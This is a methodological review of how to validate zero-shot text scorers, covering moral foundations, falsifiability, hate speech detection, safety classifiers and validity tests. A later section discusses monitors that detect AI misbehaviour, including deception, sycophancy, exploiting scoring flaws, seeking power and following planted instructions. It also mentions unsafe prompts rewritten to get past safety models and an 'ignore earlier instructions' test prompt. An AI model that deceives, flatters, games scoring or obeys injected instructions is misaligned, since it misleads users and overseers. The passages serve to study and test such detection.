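Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, sorts moral concerns into a few types, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Evidence on detecting these in text comes mostly from generative language models. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* (Pita, 2026) compares several such studies. When researchers asked GPT-4 about each foundation separately, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had marked as expressing authority. When another team showed it all the foundations at once, it marked far too many comments, and only 13% to 19% of those were correct. An entailment pipeline can also score labels separately or against each other, so it may similarly shift from marking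 too few comments to marking too many.

The best human annotator recognised authority much better than the best language model, with an F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.25. The models did better on care than on authority, and their results for care changed less with the prompt. Pita attributes this to differences in how much of a construct a reader can get from the words alone. The words usually show whether a review is positive, but whether a text expresses a moral value depends on who is affected and how the writer judges the situation.

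Pita proposes a method called grain calibration for the harder kind of construct. Researchers first split the construct into the components that its theory requires. They turn each component into yes/no questions that a model can answer reliably, and require the model to quote the words that support each answer. They then combine the answers using a stated rule.

Pita suggests three questions for detecting care. Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability? Is the welfare of a sentient being at stake? Does the writer take a position on the suffering? Without the third question, a clinical report of an injury would count as an expression of care.

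The rule is a small statistical model with a weight for each question, fitted to human labels. Researchers compare the weights with the theory. If an essential question has a weight near zero, or one question alone determines the result, they revise the questions and fit the rule again. Pita presents no data for the method and leaves a full demonstration to a later paper.

Pita designed grain calibration for generative models, which can quote a text. An entailment model returns only a number, but scoring each sentence separately would at least show which sentence scores highest.

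Some researchers already split concepts into parts for entailment models. In *STEP-EZ*, Farruque, Goebel and colleagues (2021) looked for symptoms of depression in tweets, using labels from a psychiatric manual and clinical questionnaires. They represented "low mood", for example, with "despondency", "gloom" and "despair", and a strong match with any one of these could count as a match for the symptom. This makes sense when the labels are different names for one symptom, but not when they name components that must all be present for a construct to apply.

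Pita also discusses the Insight-Inference Loop, a method by Chausson and colleagues. Researchers write a concept as short claims, score them with an entailment model, and revise the claims that perform badly. Chausson and colleagues advise making abstract claims more literal and closer to the language of the texts. Pita objects that this moves the claims away from the theory. For instance, a claim about falsifiability might become "This text mentions an experiment", which would be easier to score but would measure something else.

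### Applying the method to falsifiability

Falsifiability can be split into four components: the text names something observable, it gives a range or date, some outcome would count against the claim, and no clause explains away every contrary outcome. The table applies these components to the three test sentences and to the advertisement "This tonic cures a cold within three days, unless the patient secretly doubts it."

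| Component | Swans | "Our theory" | "Everything" | Tonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names something observable | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gives a range or date | Yes ("all") | No | Yes ("everything") | Yes |
| Some outcome would count against it | Yes | No | No | Yes, a cold that lasts a week |
| No clause excuses every outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of "yes" answers | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rule for combining the answers matters a great deal. Averaging them would give the tonic 0.75, even though its seller can blame any failure on secret doubts. The theory requires all four components, and a fitted rule can approximate this:

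probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 × number of "yes" answers − 7)))

Four "yes" answers give 0.73, while three give 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, only the claim about swans passes.

Asking whether some outcome would count against the claim is close to asking whether the claim is falsifiable. In Pita's terms, this question is too coarse because it still contains the difficult inference. We could split it further by writing down a possible observation and using an entailment model, with the claim as the premise, to check whether the two contradict each other. For example, "All swans are white" contradicts "There is a black swan in this pond", but "Everything happens for a reason" doesn't contradict "The bridge collapsed".

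This approach would use the model for the task it was trained on, and the hypothesis wouldn't need the word "falsifiable". But it is only a suggestion, and it has two problems. First, a hypothesis can contradict a claim without describing anything observable, as "Some things happen for no reason" contradicts "Everything happens for a reason". A person or another model therefore has to check that each hypothesis describes an observation. Second, if none of the proposed observations contradicts a claim, one that does may be missing from the list.

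### Shortcuts in the component scores

Splitting a construct into components doesn't stop a model from using shortcuts, as Pita acknowledges: "An audited path can still be the wrong one." For example, a scorer might detect dates by looking for digits, and so accept "Founded in 1998, our clinic restores your natural balance." The quoted evidence, "1998", is a date, but it has nothing to do with the claim about balance. Only someone who reads the quotation in context would notice.

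Quotations are even less useful for showing that a text has no clause excusing every outcome, because no passage can prove that such a clause is absent. It is better to ask whether the text contains one and quote it if so. But an answer of "no" could still mean that the model missed the clause, or that the writer will only think of an excuse later.

Pita's main defence is that badly chosen components should show up when researchers fit the rule. Essential questions may get no weight, supposedly separate questions may get correlated answers, or the combined answers may explain little of what a single direct question measures. But the fitted rule depends on the human labels, so if the labellers also treat technical-sounding claims as falsifiable, a question that only detects digits could get a large weight.

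People and models sometimes make the same mistake. Pita describes a study in which people and ChatGPT rated transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couples exchanged contact details. Both treated negations as a sign of rejection, although negations weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

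The weights can also mislead when almost every text meets a requirement. The research proposals that Wang and colleagues collected rarely differed in falsifiability. In data like this, an essential question could get a weight near zero because the answer is nearly always "yes".

Changing one component at a time, as Wang and colleagues did, is a more direct check. For example, a tester could change "Absences will fall below 5% by June" to "Absences will fall below 5% eventually". The score for the range or date should fall, and the score for naming something observable should stay about the same. If both fall, both scores probably depend on some of the same cues.

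Using several questions also gives the scorer more chances to make mistakes. If a model answers each of the four questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will answer all four correctly for only about 66% of texts. The combined score could therefore be less accurate than a single direct question, so developers should compare the two on the same labelled claims.

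## Harm and misbehaviour by AI models

"Harm" can refer to at least four properties of a text. The text can use offensive wording, show that its writer intends to hurt someone, contain information that helps people do damage, or be likely to cause damage whatever its writer intended. These properties often occur together, so a scorer with the hypothesis "This text is harmful" can do well on typical examples, and we still won't know which property it measures. The texts below each have some of these properties without the others.

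| Text | Offensive wording | Harmful intent | Dangerous information | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint that quotes the slur a colleague used | Yes | No | No | Low |
| A news report of a shooting | No | No | No | Low |
| A polite request for a poison that doctors wouldn't detect | No | Probably | No | Depends on the reply |
| A safety leaflet listing lethal doses of common medicines | No | No | Yes | Low |
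| A sincere post telling diabetics to stop taking insulin | No | No | No | High |

A forum moderator might care mainly about offensive wording, while a chatbot company needs to catch dangerous requests even when they are polite, such as a courteous request for poison. A single "harmful" score can't meet both needs. If the average score rises after a product change, nobody can tell from it whether users are being ruder or making more dangerous requests.

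Judging each construct also requires different information. Offensive words are in the text itself, but judging intent requires an inference about the writer, recognising dangerous information requires some knowledge of chemistry or medicine, and estimating damage requires knowing who will read the text. An entailment model receives only the text, so it is probably best at judging wording and worst at judging damage.

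### Hate speech and HateCheck

Hate speech is a narrower category than harm. It is language that attacks or demeans people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or disability. Insulting a bus driver for being late isn't hate speech, however crude the insult is.

In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) tested bart-large-mnli on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts. Röttger and colleagues wrote the texts after talking to NGO workers. The texts fall into 29 types, including several kinds of harmless text that a classifier could easily mistake for hate. Goldzycher and Schneider dropped the neutral class and used a threshold of 0.5.

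Goldzycher and Schneider built their hypotheses by combining a few sentence parts in every grammatical way. The best, "That contains hate speech", was right for 79.4% of the texts in HateCheck, and the two worst for 66.6%. Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity scorer, got 76.6% in an earlier test. These figures look better than they are because 68.8% of the texts are hateful, so flagging every text would have beaten the two worst hypotheses. They also chose the best hypothesis by its score on HateCheck, which inflates that score a little.

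With the best hypothesis, the model identified at least 85% of each type of hateful text. Given its overall accuracy, it can't have correctly labelled more than about two-thirds of the harmless texts. It correctly labelled 96% of neutral statements and 97% of positive statements about groups as harmless, so it wasn't just reacting to the groups' names. Most of its mistakes were on harmless texts that contained hostile language.

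To correct these mistakes, Goldzycher and Schneider added more hypotheses and combined the answers with fixed rules:

- **Target.** The model checks seven hypotheses such as "This text is about Muslims". If none of them holds, the text counts as harmless.
- **Quotation.** The software cuts out any quoted passage and replaces it with "[X]". The text counts as hateful only if the model finds the passage hateful and also finds that the rest of the text supports it.
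- **Reclaimed slurs.** If "This text is about myself" holds, the text counts as harmless, because people who reclaim a slur often apply it to themselves.
- **Animal comparisons.** A text counts as hateful if it mentions a protected group, has a negative tone and is about animals such as rats or apes.

Together, the rules raised accuracy by 7.9 points to 87.3%. The table shows the share of texts the model got right before and after.

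| Type of text | Hateful? | One hypothesis | With all the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denounces hate and quotes it | No | 0% | 100% |
| Denounces hate without quoting it | No | 0% | 9% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | No | 33% | 65% |
| Abuses an individual, but not as a member of a group | No | 8% | 79% |
| Abuses an unprotected group, such as a profession | No | 11% | 95% |
| Negates a hateful statement | No | 33% | 38% |
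| Demeans a group implicitly | Yes | 89% | 76% |
| Expresses hate with a slur | Yes | 85% | 73% |

The target rule produces most of the gains in detecting abuse, and it shows that splitting a construct into parts can work. However, the model sometimes fails to recognise a group that a text only hints at or names with a slur, and the rule then labels the text as not hateful even though the single hypothesis had identified it correctly. The rule also misses hate against groups that are not on its list.

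The perfect score on quotations is less impressive, because every text of that type denounces the hate it quotes. A rule that cleared anything containing quotation marks would also have scored 100%. Goldzycher and Schneider's rule never checks the writer's own words for hate, so it would miss a writer who quotes one hateful remark, disagrees with it and then adds another. When they extended the check to the text outside the quotation marks, the whole gain disappeared. They suggest that the model mistakes the strong negative emotion in a denunciation for hate.

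### Later tests of the same approach

Because Goldzycher and Schneider had designed the rules around errors on HateCheck, they also tested them on ETHOS, which contains 997 comments from YouTube and Reddit. The rules raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%, close to the 80.0% of a BERT model trained on ETHOS. Nearly all of the gain came from the target rule. The quotation rule, which had helped most on HateCheck, made no difference.

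*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, had less encouraging results. It applied the target, quotation and reclaimed-slur rules to a multilingual entailment model. The rules clearly helped on translated versions of HateCheck but mostly lowered performance on real tweets. The model was smaller than bart-large-mnli, so its answers to the extra hypotheses were probably less reliable, and errors in machine-translating the hypotheses may also have contributed. For ordinary use, Goldzycher and colleagues recommend training first on English hate speech and then on any labelled examples in the target language. They suggest tailored hypotheses only when developers know what kind of text to expect but have no matching training data.

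Yuzbashyan, Banar and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Zero-Shot Natural Language Inference-Based Hate Speech Detection*, tried 111 hypotheses on three entailment models and four datasets. Small changes in wording had large effects. For one model, "This text contains xenophobic content" had a macro F1 of 66.8 out of 100, while "It contains xenophobic content" had 53.0. Hypotheses that worked well on one dataset tended to work well on others with the same model, but carried over less well to other models.

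They also found that the hypothesis with the best score may not describe the hate in question. On a dataset of Facebook comments about migrants, the model flan-t5-large had an F1 of 61.6 with "This text is hostile to migrants" but 75.1 with "This text is misandric" (hostile to men). Probably the "misandric" scores just happened to separate the comments better at the 0.5 threshold, since it is very unlikely that the comments were mostly about men. Someone who chose a hypothesis only by its F1 would end up with a scorer whose name has nothing to do with what it detects.

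With its best hypothesis, each of the three zero-shot models beat classifiers trained on a different hate speech dataset from the one being tested, but lost to classifiers trained on the same dataset. For example, flan-t5-large scored 78.5 on a collection of tweets, compared with 73.6 for an ensemble trained on the Facebook comments and 83.2 for one trained on similar tweets. However, Yuzbashyan and colleagues chose the best of the 111 hypotheses on the test data, so some of the zero-shot models' advantage over classifiers trained on other data is luck.

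### Dialect

Whether wording is offensive depends on who is speaking and to whom, and annotators often know neither. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that surface features of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets learned the association and were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Annotators were significantly less likely to rate a tweet as offensive when told about its dialect.

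These were trained classifiers, so the effect may differ in size for entailment models. An entailment model with toxicity datasets in its training mix could easily inherit the bias from their labels. Even without such data, a model that treats certain words as signs of abuse will wrongly flag more text from communities that use those words among friends. The HateCheck result is consistent with this: bart-large-mnli wrongly flagged two-thirds of the reclaimed slurs.

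Overall accuracy can hide this problem when few of the test texts are in the dialect. To detect it, a company would have to compare false-alarm rates between dialects, using labels from people who speak them. Developers of newer safety models don't always make this comparison. Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, warn that their multilingual models may work less well on some dialects but give no scores by dialect.

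### Encoders trained on safety data

Opir and GLiGuard (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) belong to a newer kind of small safety model, which accepts labels as free text but is trained on large amounts of safety data. Both appeared in May 2026. They are encoders, like most entailment models, but unlike entailment models they take all the candidate labels in the same input as the text and score them in a single pass.

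GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters. It used WildGuardTrain, an existing collection of labelled examples, to learn whether prompts and responses are safe and whether a response is a refusal. GPT-4.1 labelled the unsafe examples with one of 14 categories of harm and one of 11 ways of getting around a chatbot's rules. On five sets of prompts, GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best of six models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. On four sets of responses, it scored 82.7, compared with 84.1 for the best larger model. It took 26 milliseconds to process a short text, while an 8-billion-parameter safety model took 426.

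Opir's developers started with 996 labels in three levels. Language models wrote 30 unsafe prompts for each label and rewrote some to get past existing safety models. Other labels cover harmless text on sensitive subjects, such as replies that argue against hate and advice on defending computers. Training on such examples addresses the type of mistake bart-large-mnli made on denunciations. Across 12 datasets, the largest version of Opir had an average macro F1 of 0.80, about the same as the best of the larger models.

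The training clearly improves accuracy on the kinds of harm it covers, including threats, on which BTZSC's best entailment model produced many false alarms. But Opir's training data includes parts of two collections, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, that also supply four of its 12 test sets. Opir averages 0.90 on those four, compared with 0.84 for its closest rival, Nemotron Safety Guard. On the other eight, Opir averages 0.76 and Nemotron averages 0.79. The comparison is imperfect because Nemotron's developers also used Aegis data, but Opir seems to have an advantage mainly on text similar to its training data.

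The harmless labels have had mixed success. On XSTest, which tests for false alarms using safe prompts that look unsafe, Opir assigned the right category 94% of the time, compared with 83% for GLiGuard. On the largest part of OR-Bench, which has a similar purpose, Opir scored 50% and GLiGuard 73%. Stepanov and Smechov plan to add examples like those in OR-Bench to the training data.

Zaratiana and colleagues also examined some of GLiGuard's mistakes. The model flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation. It flagged a request for marketing advice that began by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. It missed dangerous requests presented as role-play or scenes from a novel, and a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. So the model still relies partly on trigger words even after training on safety data.

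Some of the apparent mistakes were problems with the labels. One benchmark labels "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe and "Are you doing well today?" as unsafe. The second comes from a longer conversation that annotators had judged as a whole. In another benchmark, the researchers examined unsafe texts that GLiGuard missed. All were people's own accounts of injury or self-harm, and none asked for help in causing harm. This benchmark seems to measure sensitive subject matter, while GLiGuard's training labels are closer to dangerous requests. Averaging F1 over such benchmarks again mixes different constructs.

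Stepanov and Smechov call Opir's categorisation zero-shot because it accepts any labels users supply. But the published scores mostly concern violence, hate, self-harm and other subjects that the training covered, so they measure Opir's performance as a supervised classifier. They provide little evidence of how well it handles a label outside the training data, such as "encourages a child to keep secrets from their parents". Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests of GLiGuard on other sets of safety labels to future work. Anyone who needs a new label therefore has to validate it separately, as they would with an entailment model.

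### Misbehaviour that the response doesn't show

Some kinds of misbehaviour by AI models can't be identified from a response alone. Sycophancy, for example, means changing an answer to please the user. If a chatbot tells someone "Your essay is excellent", this is sycophantic only if the chatbot would have rated the same essay lower without knowing that the user wrote it. Deception means asserting something that contradicts the model's own belief, so a false statement could be either deception or an honest mistake. Researchers estimate the model's belief by asking it about the same matter separately.

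When an entailment model tests a chatbot's praise for an essay against the hypothesis "This response is sycophantic", its input includes neither the essay nor the answer the chatbot would otherwise have given. The model can only measure whether the response sounds flattering, and deserved praise for an excellent essay can sound flattering too. Rewording the hypothesis cannot solve this because it doesn't supply the missing information.

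Entailment models could still help if the pipeline collects the text they need for comparison. To test for sycophancy, a tester could ask a chatbot the same question with and without the user's opinion, then use the model to check whether the two answers contradict each other. To test for deception, the tester could compare a chatbot's statement with its answer to a neutral question about the same fact. These tests are suggestions, not established methods. The tester would have to ask each question several times because chatbots' answers also vary at random.

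### RLCDAlignBench

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of a zero-shot scorer on AI misbehaviour. It tests the typed decision model Jev on RLCDAlignBench, which is built from 44 existing benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure. The 7,193 examples come from running five small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on the benchmarks' tasks. Each benchmark's own scorer, either a fixed rule or a language model, determined whether the failure had occurred.

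By default, Jev received both the small model's input and its output. The main question used a template, such as "Does response exhibit" followed by a short description of the failure. For sycophancy, the description mentioned shifting an answer towards the user's stated belief. Six benchmarks had too few examples of one class to be useful, and seven others didn't suit a yes/no question, which left 31.

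Jev's median AUROC on these was 0.886 (95% confidence interval 0.821 to 0.952). On 25 of the 31, it beat both a simple classifier trained on the benchmark's own labels and a rule based on response length. The results varied widely within some kinds of failure.

| Failure | Benchmarks | Median AUROC | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with a harmful request (jailbreaks) | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
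| Following instructions planted by an attacker | 4 | 0.96 | 0.23 to 0.99 |
| Deception | 4 | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 1 | 0.89 | n/a |
| Exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored | 3 | 0.87 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Seeking power | 1 | 0.86 | n/a |
| Claims that the source doesn't support | 6 | 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| Violating privacy | 4 | 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| Social bias | 2 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.89 |
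| Sycophancy | 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.96 |

The AUROC of 0.23, far below chance, comes from a fault in the benchmark. Its labels were meant to record whether the model had followed a planted instruction, but they depended on whether the model had carried it out correctly. Nearly all of the 300 responses had followed the instruction.

A benchmark from SycophancyEval has a similar problem, because it counts any wrong answer as sycophantic. Under this rule, 123 of the 150 responses were sycophantic, but only 15 had moved towards the user's suggestion from the answer the model gave when the user expressed no opinion. Adding the correct answer to the input made Jev better at detecting wrong answers but worse at detecting sycophancy. Its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.94 on the benchmark's labels, but fell from 0.71 to 0.29 when Guo and colleagues used movement towards the user's suggestion as the label.

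Other added context gave smaller or less general gains. On PrivacyLens, where an assistant may reveal private details while doing a task, adding a list of the secrets raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95. Guo and colleagues treat that list as part of the answer key, because the benchmark counts only leaks of listed secrets. A company with a list of confidential fields might be able to do something similar, but few companies could list every private detail in a user's emails. Adding information that a real monitoring system could have, such as a goal stated in the model's instructions, clearly helped on only one of the four benchmarks where it had been missing.

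The experiment measured the value of adding context beyond the small model's input, which Jev already had in the default setting. That input usually included the user's opinion or the planted instruction, so the result doesn't mean that a monitor can judge a response without its context.

Most of the labels also come from automatic scorers that nobody has checked against human judgments. Jev's median AUROC was 0.949 on benchmarks with unchecked labels and 0.872 on those with validated labels. The two groups cover different tasks, so the gap may reflect difficulty, but Jev might also share some biases with the language models that supplied many of the unchecked labels. On one benchmark, two language models that judged the same responses agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.05).

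The best evidence comes from comparisons with human labels. StrongREJECT includes 1,360 responses to forbidden requests and human ratings of how much each response helped. Jev agreed with these ratings about as well as the benchmark's own scorer did (kappa of 0.809 compared with 0.811), and it ranked the responses better (AUROC of 0.971 compared with 0.929). But it did worse than the scorer on responses from GPT-3.5, with a kappa of 0.67 compared with 0.79. On a second set of responses, from HarmBench, Jev agreed with a single annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

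Both human-labelled sets cover compliance with harmful requests, where the evidence is mostly in the request and the response. They can't be used to check Jev's scores for deception or sycophancy against human judgement. The examples also come from small models, and larger models may misbehave in ways that are harder to spot.

Jev's probabilities were less dependable than its rankings. Its median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.168, compared with a null ECE of 0.074. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the benchmarks, the ECE fell to 0.047, because Jev's scores were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and these errors partly cancelled out. On a benchmark about tricking a model into granting access, Jev had an AUROC of 0.953 but an F1 of 0.095 at a threshold of 0.5, because it scored nearly every failure below 0.5. Fitting the threshold raised the F1 to 0.93.

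### Why wording mattered so little

Guo and colleagues also tested whether more specific questions would help. They wrote 15 to 40 ways of questioning Jev for each benchmark, chose the best specific one on half the examples, then tested it on the other half. The median gain in AUROC over the general question was 0.006, with a confidence interval that includes zero. This seems to conflict with Typedbench, where rewording a rule changed Jev's accuracy by 24 points, and with the large swings on hate speech.

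Part of the difference comes from the researchers' choice of metric. Guo and colleagues used AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, while the other studies used accuracy or F1. Suppose one wording gives two harmful messages scores of 0.7 and 0.6 and two harmless ones 0.4 and 0.3, while another gives the same messages 0.45, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Both wordings have an AUROC of 1, but with a threshold of 0.5, the first classifies all four messages correctly and the second misses both harmful ones.

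The tasks also differ. In Typedbench, Jev had to apply a points rule, so a misread clause could change the answer. In RLCDAlignBench, Jev mostly had to judge whether a described behaviour was present. The hate speech studies used entailment models, which may be more sensitive to wording than Jev.

Finally, the general question's description of the failure already paraphrased the benchmark's definition, so the comparison was between two fairly informative questions. Among the specific questions, adding a definition to the shortest version raised the AUROC by 0.017 on average, and adding criteria with examples raised it by 0.029. A one-word label such as "sycophantic" might do much worse than any of these questions.

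The choice of measure can't explain everything, though, because the criteria with examples raised F1 by only 0.022 on average. Individual benchmarks could still have had large gains and losses that mostly cancelled out. The hate speech studies report accuracy and F1 at a threshold of 0.5, which can't show whether a new wording changed the order of the texts or only shifted their scores.

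## How to test whether a score measures the property it is named after

No single result can prove that a score measures falsifiability or harm, but several tests that take fairly little work can show that it doesn't. The table lists eight, ordered so that later tests reuse the definition, texts and labels from earlier ones.

| Test | Result that counts against the scorer |
|---|---|
| Write a definition with inclusions and exclusions | People who have read it still disagree about most texts, so the score has no clear target |
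| Score texts that everyone agrees are high, low or borderline | Some agreed low texts score above agreed high ones |
| Compare the score with trained coders' labels | It matches the coders much less well than they match each other |
| Compare it with a different way of measuring the property | The correlation is close to zero |
| Compare it with properties it shouldn't track | It correlates with them as strongly as with its own |
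| Predict the coders' labels from length, topic and word overlap, then add the score | Adding the score doesn't improve predictions for new texts |
| Edit texts so that only the property changes | The score barely moves, or moves the wrong way |
| Edit everything except the property | The score moves about as much as when the property changes |

### A definition and some agreed examples

Two projects can use the same word for different things. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". One American project that counts protests includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while a widely used scheme for coding political events excludes them. An entailment model with the hypothesis "This text describes a protest" gives a text the same score in both projects, so it must be wrong about such rallies in one of them.

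For falsifiability, a workable definition might be "The text makes at least one claim that some possible observation would contradict." It would include false claims and dated predictions, exclude questions and claims qualified to fit any outcome, and give a rule for claims about probability. The definition is mainly for the people who check the score. It doesn't have to be part of the hypothesis, and entailment models have sometimes done worse with definitions than with short labels.

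The team then collects perhaps ten each of clearly high, clearly low and borderline texts. The most useful low texts sound as if they have the property. When Li and colleagues tested a score for gratitude, its false alarms included a sarcastic "thank you" followed by an insult. Borderline texts can show which version of the definition a scorer comes closest to, though not that the scorer is wrong.

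### Agreement with coders and with other methods

Next, trained coders label a few hundred texts without seeing the scores. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) recommends a written codebook, several labels per text, and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The correction matters most for rare properties, where even a scorer that flags a few texts at random agrees with the coders most of the time. The sample also has to be large enough to include enough examples of the property. In one published project it examines, people had labelled only 50 of 68,000 posts. If 5% of the posts had the property, those 50 would contain about two or three examples.

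Human coders and models read the same words, so the same cues can mislead both. Comparing their scores with a different kind of measurement can help detect this. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring something, and validity is agreement between two very different ways. Running the same model twice is at the reliability end. Rewording the hypothesis is slightly further along, and comparing the model with human coders is further still. For a score of customers' anger, comparing the model with a survey that asked the customers how they felt would be near the validity end.

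*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for a generative language model. The model rated 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI for concern about safety, rights and explainability. The people and organisations that wrote them had also answered survey questions on the same three subjects. Five runs of the model agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99. But the ratings correlated with the survey answers at only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

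The correlations could be low even if the model's ratings of the submissions were accurate. The prompt was about whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey question was about how concerned the respondent was. Respondents may also write differently for a public audience. Business associations expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less. So the ratings may measure publicly expressed concern well, but researchers can't substitute them for the survey.

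### Campbell and Fiske's table

Campbell and Fiske's method is to measure at least two properties in at least two ways, then correlate every measure with every other. The table below shows these correlations for falsifiability and formality, measured on 200 texts. All the numbers are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Entailment: falsifiability | Entailment: formality | Human: falsifiability | Human: formality |
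|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment: falsifiability | (0.80) | | | |
| Entailment: formality | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Human: falsifiability | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.70) | |
| Human: formality | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.80) |

Two measures of the same property should correlate clearly above zero. The entailment scores and human ratings do, at 0.45 for falsifiability and 0.60 for formality. These correlations should also be higher than those between measures that differ in both property and method. The falsifiability correlation is only slightly higher, because the entailment score for falsifiability correlates at 0.40 with human ratings of formality.

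Next, a measure should correlate more strongly with another measure of the same property than with a measure of a different property that uses the same method. The scorer fails this comparison. Its entailment scores for falsifiability and formality correlate at 0.70, while human ratings of the two properties correlate at only 0.25. The properties themselves therefore can't explain the 0.70, and the falsifiability score mostly measures the method. Campbell and Fiske also check whether the correlations between properties follow the same pattern under each method, which requires at least three properties.

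A team that had calculated only the 0.45 might have reported moderate validity. To find out why the two entailment scores correlate, the team could take texts that have nothing to do with gardening and score them on a hypothesis such as "This text is about gardening". If those scores also correlate strongly with the other two, the model probably gives some texts high scores regardless of the hypothesis. If they don't, the model may be responding to formal language when the hypothesis is about falsifiability.

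The number of texts matters too. With 200 texts, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.33 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.45 and 0.62 to 0.76 for the correlation of 0.70. With 50 texts, the intervals would overlap, at about 0.20 to 0.65 and 0.52 to 0.82.

There is no agreed minimum for the gap between the correlations. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which gave personality questionnaires to language models, required the correlation between two tests of the same trait to exceed their correlations with tests of other traits by more than 0.40 on average. In the invented table, the correlation of 0.45 exceeds the two correlations between scores that share neither property nor method (0.40 and 0.20) by an average of only 0.15.

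Real correlation tables often look this bad. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with those of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy measured by a word-association test.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found a similar problem with G-Eval, which prompts a language model to rate summaries. Across 17 summarising systems, the GPT-4 version's coherence score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with experts' ratings of coherence and 0.75 with their ratings of fluency. With only 17 systems, that difference could be chance, but G-Eval's scores for different qualities also often correlated with each other above 0.70. Xiao and colleagues thought another measure, SummaQA, might be a better choice for factual consistency because it didn't respond to the other qualities,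 even though it correlated slightly less with the experts' ratings.

The experts also had some trouble distinguishing the properties. One expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.71, about as strongly as different experts' ratings of coherence correlated with each other (0.69 to 0.81). A team should therefore check whether its coders can distinguish the properties before treating their ratings as the standard.

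A good table of correlations isn't conclusive either, because methods that share a flaw can agree with each other and still be wrong. *EviDial* (2026), a study of detecting depression from dialogue, compared nine symptoms across five protocols. Scores for the same symptom correlated at 0.74 on average across protocols, while scores for different symptoms correlated at 0.31 within a protocol. *EviDial* cautions that these figures don't independently confirm construct validity.

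### Correcting for unreliability

Random error makes correlations weaker, so a low correlation may mean that the measures are noisy rather than that they measure different things. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

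If a score correlates at 0.56 with human ratings, and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.56 / √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. This estimates what the correlation would be if neither measure had random error.

In the invented table, the correction raises the correlation of 0.45 to 0.60 and the correlation of 0.70 to 0.85. The second is still higher, so noise in the measures doesn't explain why the falsifiability score correlates more strongly with the formality score. But the 0.85 is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the two measures' errors are independent, and both scores come from the same model.

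The result also depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. Running an entailment model twice gives a reliability of 1, which would raise the 0.56 to only 0.67. Reliability across equivalent wordings is usually more relevant. Two reliabilities of 0.5 would raise the 0.56 to 1.12. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a result like this means that the reliability estimates are too low, the errors aren't independent, or the sample is too small.

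A report should also give the uncorrected 0.56, because a pipeline has to use the noisy score. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend building the correction into Campbell and Fiske's table from the start. They measure each property with several indicators, estimate the correlations with measurement error removed, and test the comparisons statistically. For an entailment score, the indicators could be several wordings of a hypothesis. But Marsh and colleagues demonstrate the method on 18,047 people, and it probably needs far more data than most teams have.

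### The Construct Validity Protocol

Li and colleagues arrange many of these tests into a Construct Validity Protocol. They wrote it for scores computed from embeddings rather than for entailment models. Researchers start with a definition, a list of properties that might interfere (such as topic, length and style), and a set of agreed examples. They then design the score to reduce that interference. Finally, they report results on up to five "validity cards":

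- how stable the score is under small, defensible changes to the method
- how well it agrees with an independent measure of the property
- whether it differs from the interfering properties and adds information beyond them
- whether it separates the agreed high and low examples
- whether it predicts outcomes that the theory says it should

The card on interfering properties uses three regressions. The first predicts the score from topic, length and style. The second predicts the human label from the same features, and the third predicts the label from those features and the score. If the score measures something beyond those features, the third regression should predict the labels of new texts better than the second.

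Li and colleagues tested whether their gratitude score captured more than length, style and topic. Length and style explained 2% of the variation in the score, and topic features explained 78%. Together, these features predicted the human label with an AUROC of 0.966 without the score and 0.983 with it, so the score did add some information.

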